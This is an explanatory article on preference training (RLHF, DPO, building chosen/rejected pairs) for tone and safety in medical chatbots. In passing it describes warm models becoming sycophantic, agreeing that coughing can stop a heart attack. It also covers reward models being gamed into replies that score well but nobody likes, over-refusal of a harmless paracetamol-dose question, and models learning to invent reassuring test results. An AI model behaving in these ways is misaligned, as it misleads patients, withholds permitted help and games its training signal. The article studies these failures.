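# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models for tone and safety in medical advice

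## How preference training works and why it is used for medical advice

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on comparisons between replies. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Training then makes the model's replies more like the preferred ones. Developers of medical chatbots use this method to make advice clearer, kinder, and less often harmful or overconfident.

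Suppose a patient writes that she has had a cold for five days and her mucus has turned green, and asks whether she needs antibiotics. One reply is: "Purulent discharge is not an indication for antibiotics. Viral upper respiratory infection is self-limiting. Do not take antibiotics. Seek review if symptoms persist beyond ten days or if dyspnoea develops." Another is: "Five days of that is miserable, and plenty of people worry when the colour changes. The green comes from your own immune cells, so it doesn't mean you have a bacterial infection. Antibiotics don't work on colds and can upset your stomach. Most colds are better within ten days or so. If yours isn't, or if you get short of breath, it's a good idea to see a doctor."

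Both replies are medically correct and give the same advice, but most people would rather get the kinder one. The two replies, the patient's message and a note of which reply is better make up a preference pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual names for the replies, "chosen" for the better one and "rejected" for the worse one.

Real preference pairs can differ in more than tone. For *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) took short replies that doctors had posted online and had a language model rewrite them in a soothing tone. The rewrite became the chosen reply and the doctor's original became the rejected one. In one example, a patient whose eardrum burst seven years ago asks why the ear still hurts. The doctor answers, roughly, that an eardrum heals the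 way cut skin does. The soothing version calls the worry understandable and explains that scar tissue can cause discomfort, but it also suggests avoiding loud noises, which the doctor never mentioned. Someone might prefer this version for its kindness or for the extra advice, but a preference pair records only which reply was chosen, not why.

### From predicting text to answering patients

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and it provides much of the model's medical knowledge.

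A pretrained model is not yet good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, produces George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. If a patient typed a question about a rash into a purely pretrained model, it might answer, or it might generate more questions about rashes, as if continuing a page from a health forum.

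Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this. Developers collect messages paired with good replies and train the model to reproduce those replies token by token. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, describe SFT as "simply training the model to mimic reference responses". In medicine, the reference might be a doctor's diagnosis or a doctor's reply to a patient.

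Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change tone by itself. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used only SFT to make five models warmer, training them on 3,667 messages paired with replies they had rewritten in a friendlier style. For the models with publicly available weights (the numbers that training adjusts), they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of extra ones.

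### What a comparison adds

SFT can make a model warmer, but it raises the probability of good replies without directly penalizing bad ones. Preference training uses rejected replies to address this. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed the problem in *ORPO* by training a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen replies from a public collection of preference pairs. During training, the rejected replies also became more probable, and some ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

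This happens because the two replies about antibiotics share a topic, a recommendation and a time limit of ten days. A model that gets better at writing the kinder reply also gets better at writing about colds in general, including in the impersonal, technical style of the other reply.

Preference training makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, so it acts mostly on the features that differ between them. Lambert adds that SFT updates the model token by token, whereas preference training adjusts it at the level of the whole reply. That suits tone, which seldom depends on a single word. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and his example resembles the antibiotics pair. It compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, a blunt one that in effect says "stop overthinking it" and a warmer one that treats the panic as normal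 and suggests a quick practice run.

Models can also learn about facts from rejected replies. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Wrong answers that sounded plausible worked far better than other negative examples. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review article, describes a medical case. Researchers wanted to stop a model that drafts radiology reports from inventing comparisons with earlier scans. They trained it on preference pairs, and it learned to leave out the invented comparisons with no loss of clinical accuracy.

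Researchers have not settled how much comparisons add beyond supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in medicine. Savage and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after a further round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. On open-ended questions from medical board exams, Llama's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% with SFT and then to 36% with DPO. Mistral's rose from 22% to 33% and then to 40%. DPO also improved the sorting of patients' messages by whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer them. On a simple task with a clear rule, spotting descriptions of urinary tract infections, all the improvement came from SFT.

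But a model that gets DPO after SFT has also had more training, which alone could explain some of the gain. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about medical images. DPO raised accuracy by up to about 4%, and comparable amounts of extra SFT raised it about as much. Savage and colleagues did not run a matched comparison, but they chose the length of each training run by finding where errors levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have closed their gap. *MedLLM* (2026), on a very small medical model, found that DPO sharply widened the difference in probability between right and wrong answers but barely changed how many answers were right. All of these experiments scored medical tasks, and none measured tone. For tone, the case for training on comparisons rests more on how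 the method works than on head-to-head results.

### Reward models and the shortcut around them

The best-known way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard sequence of training steps, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

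The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example replies, then used these for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors also ranked the model's different replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies as the contractors would have. Finally, the language model generated new replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made high-scoring replies more likely.

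RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. If they train against it for too long, the language model can produce replies that score well but that nobody likes.

Contractors preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that it had learned human values in general. A medical version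 would likewise reflect the preferences of whoever ranked the replies, and doctors and patients may prefer different ones.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips both the reward model and the trial and error. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected replies relative to the reference model. Many variants and alternatives have followed. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), for example, needs only single replies labelled good or bad, not pairs. The term "preference optimisation" covers all these methods, including RLHF.

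### Terms for the manner of a reply

Tone is the manner of a reply, as distinct from its medical content. For example, "self-limiting" and "better within ten days or so" differ far more in tone than in substance. Two parts of tone that come up often are warmth and directiveness. Warmth is how much a reply leads the reader to infer friendliness and good intent. "Five days of that is miserable" probably reads as warm. Directiveness is how far a reply tells the patient what to do, as opposed to setting out options and reasons. "Do not take antibiotics" is directive, while "Antibiotics don't work on colds and can upset your stomach" leaves the patient to draw the conclusion. A more directive reply is sometimes better, since someone with crushing chest pain should read "call an ambulance now" before anything else.

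Overconfidence means stating a medical claim with more certainty than the evidence or the patient's details allow, such as calling a mole harmless from a one-line description. Over-refusal means declining a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a parent the maximum daily dose of children's paracetamol because the question looks like one about overdoses.

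Sycophancy is agreeing with what the user believes or wants when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for it by adding a mistaken belief to a question, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example of how warmth may reduce accuracy. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, while a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and go along with it.

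Measuring any of these takes a judge, who can be a doctor, a patient, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades replies. The judge can work from a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians often write and that the judge checks one at a time. A rubric for the antibiotics question might give a point for mentioning shortness of breath as a reason to see a doctor.

### Why the manner of medical advice matters

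Many people now ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. The growth was probably slower than those dates suggest, because OpenAI was already using the 230 million figure in January, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, but polling also shows widespread and growing use. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found in June that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

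KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll from March, found that about one in five of those who had asked AI about health gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports that, in the same poll, about 42% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health never followed up with a professional, so the chatbot's reply may well have been the last advice they received. People also ask chatbots about other people's health. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare in October 2026.

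PBS's *why so americans are using ai for health guidance* describes a Gallup poll in which recent users split almost evenly between trusting the accuracy of AI health information, distrusting it and doing neither. This leaves considerable room for an answer's wording to influence what users decide to do. A brusque command may put off someone who was already doubtful, and a confident "nothing to worry about" may keep someone at home who should go to a clinic.

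These figures measure how many people ask and what they say they do next, so the effect of tone on behaviour is an inference from them. That inference is easy to make in the antibiotics example, because a patient who doesn't know that dyspnoea means shortness of breath can read the whole technical reply and miss the symptom that should send her to a doctor.

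## Deciding what a better medical reply is

A preference pair records only which reply was chosen, so developers have to decide beforehand what makes a reply better. They first write a specification for annotators, the people who compare the replies. It describes what to look for and what to do when two good qualities conflict. Without it, each annotator judges tone by their own standard.

Those private ideas easily get mixed up with opinions about the advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations that were nearly identical until the treatment advice at the end. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines, while the other prescribed what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for a cold. Some participants called the second chatbot "more empathetic"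 or "smarter overall", although only its prescriptions differed. If a developer asks which reply is kinder, some annotators may pick the one whose advice they like.

### Four properties that "good tone" merges

"Good tone" usually covers at least four properties: plain wording, warmth, directiveness and how sure the reply sounds. Some evidence suggests that these vary separately. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained students scored 13 features of doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 65 medical questions from Reddit. In ChatGPT's replies, reassurance tended to appear alongside validation of the patient's feelings. Directive language tended to appear with step-by-step structure instead, and jargon with biomedical detail. None of the 13 features measured how sure a reply sounded, so a developer who used the list would have to add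 that.

An annotator can check for plain wording by underlining every word that a reader without medical training might have to look up and every sentence that needs a second reading. A chatbot's answers can still be hard to read when it draws on material written for patients. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) tested MIND, a psychiatry chatbot that used only patient-education resources. MIND's answers were at roughly an 11th-grade reading level, and ChatGPT's were at a 9th-grade level. The American Medical Association recommends a 6th-grade level.

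A simpler reply is worse if it leaves out a qualification the reader needs. "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain" is easier to read than "Ibuprofen is fine for most people with back pain, but not if you have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer", but it is dangerous for some readers. An annotator should therefore list the qualifications that matter before comparing two replies for simplicity.

To judge warmth, the annotator looks for sentences that respond to the patient's feelings or circumstances. Ruben and colleagues scored validation and reassurance separately, which is worth copying because reassurance often makes a medical claim and validation usually doesn't. One of their patients was a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta. The patient had read that people who go untreated live to 35 on average, and was terrified. The doctor promised "you will not drop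 dead suddenly", but the same reply listed aortic dissection, a tear that can kill suddenly, among the complications. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable and made no promises. A simple rule for annotators is that every comforting sentence has to be medically accurate.

A reply's verbs show how directive it is. "Stop taking it" and "you must" are directive, while "you could" and "some people prefer" leave the decision with the patient. A reply can be both directive and warm, as in "I know this is frightening, but call an ambulance now." A non-directive reply fails when it leaves out an instruction the patient needs.

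Words such as "is", "probably" and "might" express how certain a claim is, and the annotator checks each one against the evidence and what the patient has said. A reply can be overconfident, but it can also hedge so much that it hides the answer. The 28-year-old asked whether the outlook was good if the diagnosis was confirmed. ChatGPT replied that it depended on many factors and recommended an evaluation by a cardiologist, though the patient was already seeing one. The doctor said yes, the chances were good, and explained which tests would confirm or rule out the diagnosis. Hedging does less harm when the answer comes first, followed by what would change it.

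### How directive to be in three cases

Suppose a carer writes, "My mum has dementia, and every evening she gets agitated and tries to leave the house. What can I do?" Several things are reasonable to try, and the carer knows the mother far better than the model does, so a good reply might explain that evening agitation often has a trigger, such as pain, hunger, tiredness or noise, then suggest a few changes and ask which trigger seems most likely. But it must also say firmly that the mother should see a doctor the same day if the agitation came on over hours or days, because an infection or a new medicine could be causing it.

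Someone else writes, "I've had a tight pain in my chest for twenty minutes and now it's going down my arm. Did I pull something at the gym?" The reply should open with "Call an ambulance now." It can then say that the cause might be a strained muscle, but that pain like this can be a heart attack and nobody can rule one out by message. A gentler reply, such as "You could rest and see whether it eases, or you might consider getting checked," could kill someone. The specification needs separate entries for directiveness and certainty because the right reply here is as directive as possible while openly unsure of the diagnosis.

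Models can underestimate how urgent a medical case is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians and found that it rated true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

A third person writes: "I forgot my tablet last night. Should I take two tonight?" For most medicines the answer is no, and the reply should start with that. But there are exceptions, such as a missed combined contraceptive pill, when it may be right to take two on the same day. Since the patient hasn't named the medicine, a good reply might be: "Don't take two for now. Which medicine is it, and when was the missed dose due?" It could add that a pharmacist can answer quickly, which matters most for drugs such as insulin or blood thinners.

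A less directive reply isn't better for every message. If annotators always chose it, training would probably help the carer, but endanger the person with chest pain and leave the third person guessing. Leaving out an instruction can harm a patient just as giving a wrong one can, and NOHARM, a safety test covered later, counts such omissions as harm. A more useful rule is to give an instruction when one course is clearly right or delay is dangerous, and to set out options when several are reasonable and the choice depends on what the patient values.

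Clinicians already vary their directiveness in this way. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) includes ten real replies from a Tennessee medical centre. Staff told a patient whose blood pressure drug was causing a cough to stop taking it and start another. They suggested melatonin to a patient who couldn't sleep. They firmly recommended that a pregnant patient with rectal bleeding see a specialist, then asked whether she wanted the referral.

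### When to leave the choice to the patient

Doctors and counsellors worked on this problem long before chatbots. In shared decision-making, the clinician and the patient choose a treatment together. The model that Glyn Elwyn and colleagues published in 2012 has three steps: tell the patient that there is a choice, describe the options, and help the patient work out which one suits them. In non-directive counselling, which the psychologist Carl Rogers developed in the 1940s, the counsellor tries not to recommend anything. Genetic counsellors later adopted it to avoid steering people's decisions about having children. Both approaches suit decisions that depend on the patient's own values, but when someone needs an ambulance, the reply should tell them to call one rather than list it among several options.

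Even when there is a real choice, people differ in how much guidance they want. In *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of health-coaching chatbots, 67.7% of users ranked a facilitative style first, ahead of a directive style and a question-based one. Users with a lot of chatbot experience were more likely to prefer the directive style.

In Bangalore, some participants took short, directive language as a sign of competence and found a chatbot that offered options less believable. Across three illnesses, 54% of participants mostly preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines, which was not a statistically significant majority. The guideline-following chatbot was preferred by 64% of participants with a degree and 28% of those without.

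Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the same guideline advice with a short explanation added. The explanation for a toddler with diarrhoea was that antidiarrhoeal medicine works quickly but isn't recommended for children under two. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. When patients resist correct advice, giving a reason may work better than making the advice less directive.

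### Whose preferences to use

Early studies mostly asked clinicians to judge which reply was better. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, describes the best-known one, in which Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's replies to patients on Reddit with doctors' replies. Clinicians chose ChatGPT's replies 78.6% of the time. The review found that later studies had mixed results, often favouring AI.

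Patients have since also preferred AI replies, though by smaller margins. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all of them patients, at Duke University's health system. Each received up to three invented exchanges about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer. They rated GPT-3.5's replies higher than human-written ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale for satisfaction and by 0.43 points for feeling cared for. The AI replies were also longer and more detailed, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

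Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the reply. Cavalier and colleagues found that satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the message named AI as the author than when it named a clinician. Ruben and colleagues reused ChatGPT's 2023 replies and asked 1,454 members of the public to rate one reply each. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when readers believed a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. Annotators should therefore not know where a reply came from.

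Patients and clinicians can also reach opposite conclusions about the same replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 4,257 online consultations between Chinese cancer patients and their oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then judged both sets of replies. The table gives the share of replies that each group rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

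| Patient's question | Who judged | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Making treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Making treatment decisions | Patients | 70% | 17% |

On treatment decisions, patients also found GPT-4's replies less complete and much less trustworthy. Perhaps a reply that doesn't settle the question feels uncaring to someone deciding on cancer treatment, though Bai and colleagues didn't test this. The study included only 20 patients and used a model from 2023, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal. A developer who used only the oncologists' ratings would have trained the model towards a style these patients disliked.

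Newer models do well with both patients and physicians, though the two groups made different comparisons. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, published in July 2026, found that patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital websites. They often praised the answers' clarity and detail. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that a panel of physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. That evaluation covered 3,500 replies and included communication as well as accuracy, but patients did not rate the replies.

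Clinicians also disagree with one another. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, a model grades replies against rubrics written by physicians. To check the model's grading, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met some of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. The rate was 25.8% for cases about emergency referrals and 19.2% for those about hedging.

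Removing unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained, but developers can address missing context. In the missed-dose example, they can either name the drug in the message or specify that the better reply asks for it.

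Smaller studies suggest that taste and professional role also affect which replies people prefer. In the test of MIND, four early-career psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's replies 71.7% of the time, while two late-career psychiatrists did so 46.1% of the time. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), two clinical psychology experts made opposite choices between the same replies, partly because one wanted the answer to come more gradually. TechTarget describes a study of AI-drafted replies in which physicians preferred concise, neutral drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones.

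It makes sense for patients and clinicians to judge different aspects of a reply. Patients are the better judges of whether it is clear and makes them feel understood, but the Bangalore results show that they may prefer the wrong treatment, so clinicians should decide whether the advice is correct, how urgent it is and how certain it should sound. When two clinicians disagree about a pair, a developer can add the missing details or leave the pair out rather than rely on a single vote.

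### OpenAI's physician review programme

OpenAI runs the largest publicly described effort of this kind. It works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, covering 49 languages and 26 specialties, who had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies by June 2026. The physicians note where a reply misses context, sounds too confident, should be clearer about next steps or should more directly encourage someone to get care. OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. A rubric can require a firmer instruction in one conversation and more options in another, which a general preference for gentle replies can't do.

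Many of these physicians also worked on HealthBench, according to Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, so similar disagreements probably arise in the review programme. OpenAI's June account includes neither a disagreement rate nor a description of how the reviews enter training. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, company executives said only that the physicians help "train and evaluate" its health features. OpenAI might use the reviews to make preference pairs, to score replies during reinforcement learning, or mainly to test trained models.

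## Building the preference pairs

Once they have a specification, developers need preference pairs that follow it, usually thousands. They can ask clinicians to rank replies, save the changes clinicians make to drafts, collect ratings from patients, have a model judge apply a rubric, or rewrite one reply into a better and a worse version. Each source has its own drawbacks and introduces different errors into the data.

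### Clinicians' rankings

The most direct method is to show clinicians two replies and ask which is better. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *IIMedGPT* for a Chinese medical chatbot built on Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Their preference data consisted of 10,000 random samples from the model's training set and 5,000 from outside it. Medical postgraduates or clinical doctors labelled the data using three criteria, ranked by importance, and a medical expert settled any disagreements.

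| Priority | Criterion | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Gives accurate and safe information, admits ignorance, declines unethical requests |
| 2 | Professionalism | Understands the question, asks for any details it needs |
| 3 | Fluency | Explains complex information simply, stays friendly, enthusiastic and consistent |

Because safety comes first, tone matters only when two replies are about equally safe and professional. The criteria group plain wording with friendliness under one heading and leave out directiveness. They also include enthusiasm, which would be out of place in a reply about chest pain.

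Rankings by clinicians can be fairly cheap. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 7,034 medical pairs from public collections, where the existing labels mostly reflected the views of ordinary users. Three physicians relabelled each pair, and physicians also corrected a rubric for it. The work involved 111 physicians, took 632 hours in total and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per pair. If the 632 hours cover all of this work, physicians spent less than six minutes per pair on three votes and at least two rubric reviews, so some of the votes were probably quick.

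### Clinicians' edits

Some hospitals already use models to draft replies to patients, and clinicians correct the drafts before sending them. Each corrected draft gives a preference pair, in which the edited version is the chosen reply and the original draft is the rejected one. These pairs take almost no extra work to collect, and the two replies share every sentence that the clinician left alone. They also accumulate quickly. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used 146,681 sets of patient message, AI draft and final reply, which Stanford's health system had produced in about three months.

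Clinicians' edits can draw on information the model doesn't have. Suppose a draft reads "We'll contact you when your results are in", and the doctor looks up the results and changes it to "Your potassium was normal this morning." A model trained on that pair may learn to make up reassuring test results.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 appointments that an AI scribe had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. They then simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries and trained three small models on the results. Training on the raw edits made the summaries cover more of what a clinician would include, but also made them less faithful to the patient's records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and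 found the untrained model's version better supported in eight.

When Jeong and colleagues undid the unsupported edits before training, the summaries kept much of the improvement. The nurse practitioners found them at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten cases. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clinical notes, not preference training on messages to patients. Preference training on raw edits could do more damage, because it would also lower the probability of the draft that left out the unknown result.

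Other edits reflect one clinician's habits, such as a liking for bullet points, and are harder to filter out. In one test, the model that sorted the edits agreed with experts 78% of the time on whether the records supported an edit, but only 52% of the time on whether an edit was a personal preference.

Clinicians' personal habits strongly affect their replies. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had three clinicians answer the same 40 patient messages. They estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft would save another only 24% of the editing. Some clinicians thought that telling patients what to do if they got worse was more of a burden than a benefit. A developer who trained on one clinic's edits could produce a model that omits this advice.

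### Patients' ratings and model judges

Patients' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 300 members of the public, using 30 answers from doctors, 30 AI answers that physicians had judged accurate and 30 they had judged less accurate. On average, participants found the less accurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and they were often willing to follow them. The three sets of answers were similar in length, so length doesn't explain the result.

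The relabelled pairs in *ClinAlign* also show a gap between clinicians and the public. Individual physicians agreed with the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. It therefore makes sense to have clinicians remove inaccurate replies first, then ask patients to choose among the rest.

A model judge is much cheaper than either group and can apply the same rubric to every pair, but its verdict may depend on which reply comes first. *ConRub-Med* (2026) therefore runs each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and accepts a preference only if the same reply wins both times. The judge's instructions also state that a longer answer is not better unless it is more correct.

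The judge also needs a good rubric. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft the rubrics, and two physicians had to approve each one. About a quarter needed more than one round of revision. The researchers then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. A model used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions. Under one principle, a response to a case that might be serious should use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when and where to get emergency care.

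### Rewriting one reply into two

Rewriting gives the developer the most control over what differs between the replies. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used real summaries of clinical notes as the chosen texts and versions with invented facts as the rejected ones. Tsai and Chen did something similar for tone with their soothing rewrites of doctors' replies.

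Seegmiller and colleagues identified eight themes in clinicians' replies, including empathy, questions about symptoms and backup plans. They took 8,000 replies from a fine-tuned model and had a second model make an "enhanced" version of each by adding one theme and a "corrupted" version by removing one. To see which pairs worked best, they trained models on each combination and scored the results from 0 to 1 by comparing them with replies that nurses had written to real patient messages.

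| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Match in content | Match in themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | Original | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Original | Corrupted | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Enhanced | Corrupted | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Seegmiller and colleagues chose the enhanced-over-corrupted pairs, which had the best combined score. On these messages, the resulting models did no better overall than models trained with SFT alone, which scored 0.14 and 0.60. But across all the test messages, the share of replies containing questions about symptoms rose from 2% after SFT to 29%, close to the clinicians' 36%. Training on pairs that differ mainly in one theme can evidently change how often that theme appears in replies.

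Rewriting can also add an unintended difference between the two replies. If the chosen reply always comes from a rewriting model and the rejected reply never does, the trained model may simply learn to write like the rewriter. The same problem arises when different authors write the two replies. For one task, Savage and colleagues used GPT-4's summaries as the chosen texts and those of Llama 2, a weaker model, as the rejected ones, so their model may have partly learned GPT-4's style.

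Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each reply twice, so that any other changes the model tended to make would appear in both versions. To study jargon, for example, they had the model add jargon to a reply, then rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewrites and set the original aside.

### Why the differences must not all change together

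If every chosen reply is warm, short, plain and non-directive, and every rejected reply is cold, long, technical and directive, these properties are confounded, and nobody can tell from the labels which of them made the chosen replies better. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "attribution ambiguity".

If a reward model gives a reply points for each of the four properties, the difference in total points determines how strongly it prefers one reply to another. Under the usual formula, a 4-point lead means a 98% probability of preferring that reply. A model trained on 1,000 pairs in which all four properties change together could give 4 points for warmth alone, 4 points for shortness alone, or 1 point for each property. The chosen reply leads by 4 points in every pair under each of these scoring methods, so all three fit the data equally well.

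We compared how the three versions rank a warm, long reply against a cold, short one that is otherwise the same, when a patient's question calls for the warm, long reply. The version that rewards warmth ranks the warm reply higher 98% of the time, the version that rewards shortness does so 2% of the time, and the version that rewards everything equally shows no clear preference. Training may favour whichever property is easiest to detect, and length is much easier to detect than kindness.

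A better set of 1,000 pairs might look like this.

| What differs between the replies | Pairs | Which reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth only | 200 | The warmer one |
| Wording only | 200 | The plainer one |
| Length only, with padding in the longer reply | 100 | The shorter one |
| Directiveness only, when several options are reasonable | 100 | The less directive one |
| Directiveness only, when one course is clearly right | 100 | The more directive one |
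| Length, with a necessary warning in the longer reply | 100 | The longer one |
| Warmth and accuracy, with a medical error in the warmer reply | 200 | The accurate one |

In 700 of these pairs, only one property changes. In the confounded set, a model could get every pair right by always picking the shorter reply. In this set, that rule gets 100 pairs right and 100 wrong and picks at random on the other 800, so it scores about 50%. Always picking the warmer reply or the less directive one also scores about 50%. Always picking the plainer reply scores about 60%, which is acceptable because plainer wording should win when nothing else differs.

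The pairs in which the warm reply loses are meant to train the model to put accuracy above warmth. Suppose a parent asks whether honey is safe for a ten-month-old with a cough. A warm but wrong reply is "What a thoughtful idea! A little honey will soothe that poor throat." The chosen reply is correct but not very kind: "No. Honey can cause botulism in babies under one." The 200 pairs that differ only in warmth keep the model from learning to be cold for its own sake.

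The more directive reply must be preferred when delay is dangerous. If someone writes that their father's face has drooped on one side and his speech is slurred, "Call an ambulance now" must be preferred to "You may want to have him checked." The more directive reply is preferred in half of the directiveness pairs and rejected in the other half, so the model can't do well by always favoring the same style and has to take the user's message into account.

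Real replies are harder to match than these examples. Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used ChatGPT's underlying model to rewrite 5,000 replies from doctors to be more informative and empathetic. The median length rose from 562 to 1,243 characters. They used the rewrites for SFT, but if a developer paired each one with its original, warmth, detail and length would all differ between the two. The developer could trim the rewrite or add useful detail to the original, then have a clinician confirm that the medical content matches.

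Wang and colleagues automated part of this work. They started from a criterion, such as citing good sources, then generated questions where it might matter and 20 replies to each. One model judge scored every reply on the criterion, and another, which didn't see the criterion, scored overall quality. The researchers dropped questions where meeting the criterion didn't improve overall quality. From the remaining questions, they discarded pairs of replies if the difference in criterion scores was less than 0.6 times the difference in overall quality, because something else probably explained much of the quality gap. For example, they would discard a pair that differed by 3 points on the criterion and 6 in overall quality, a ratio of 0.5.

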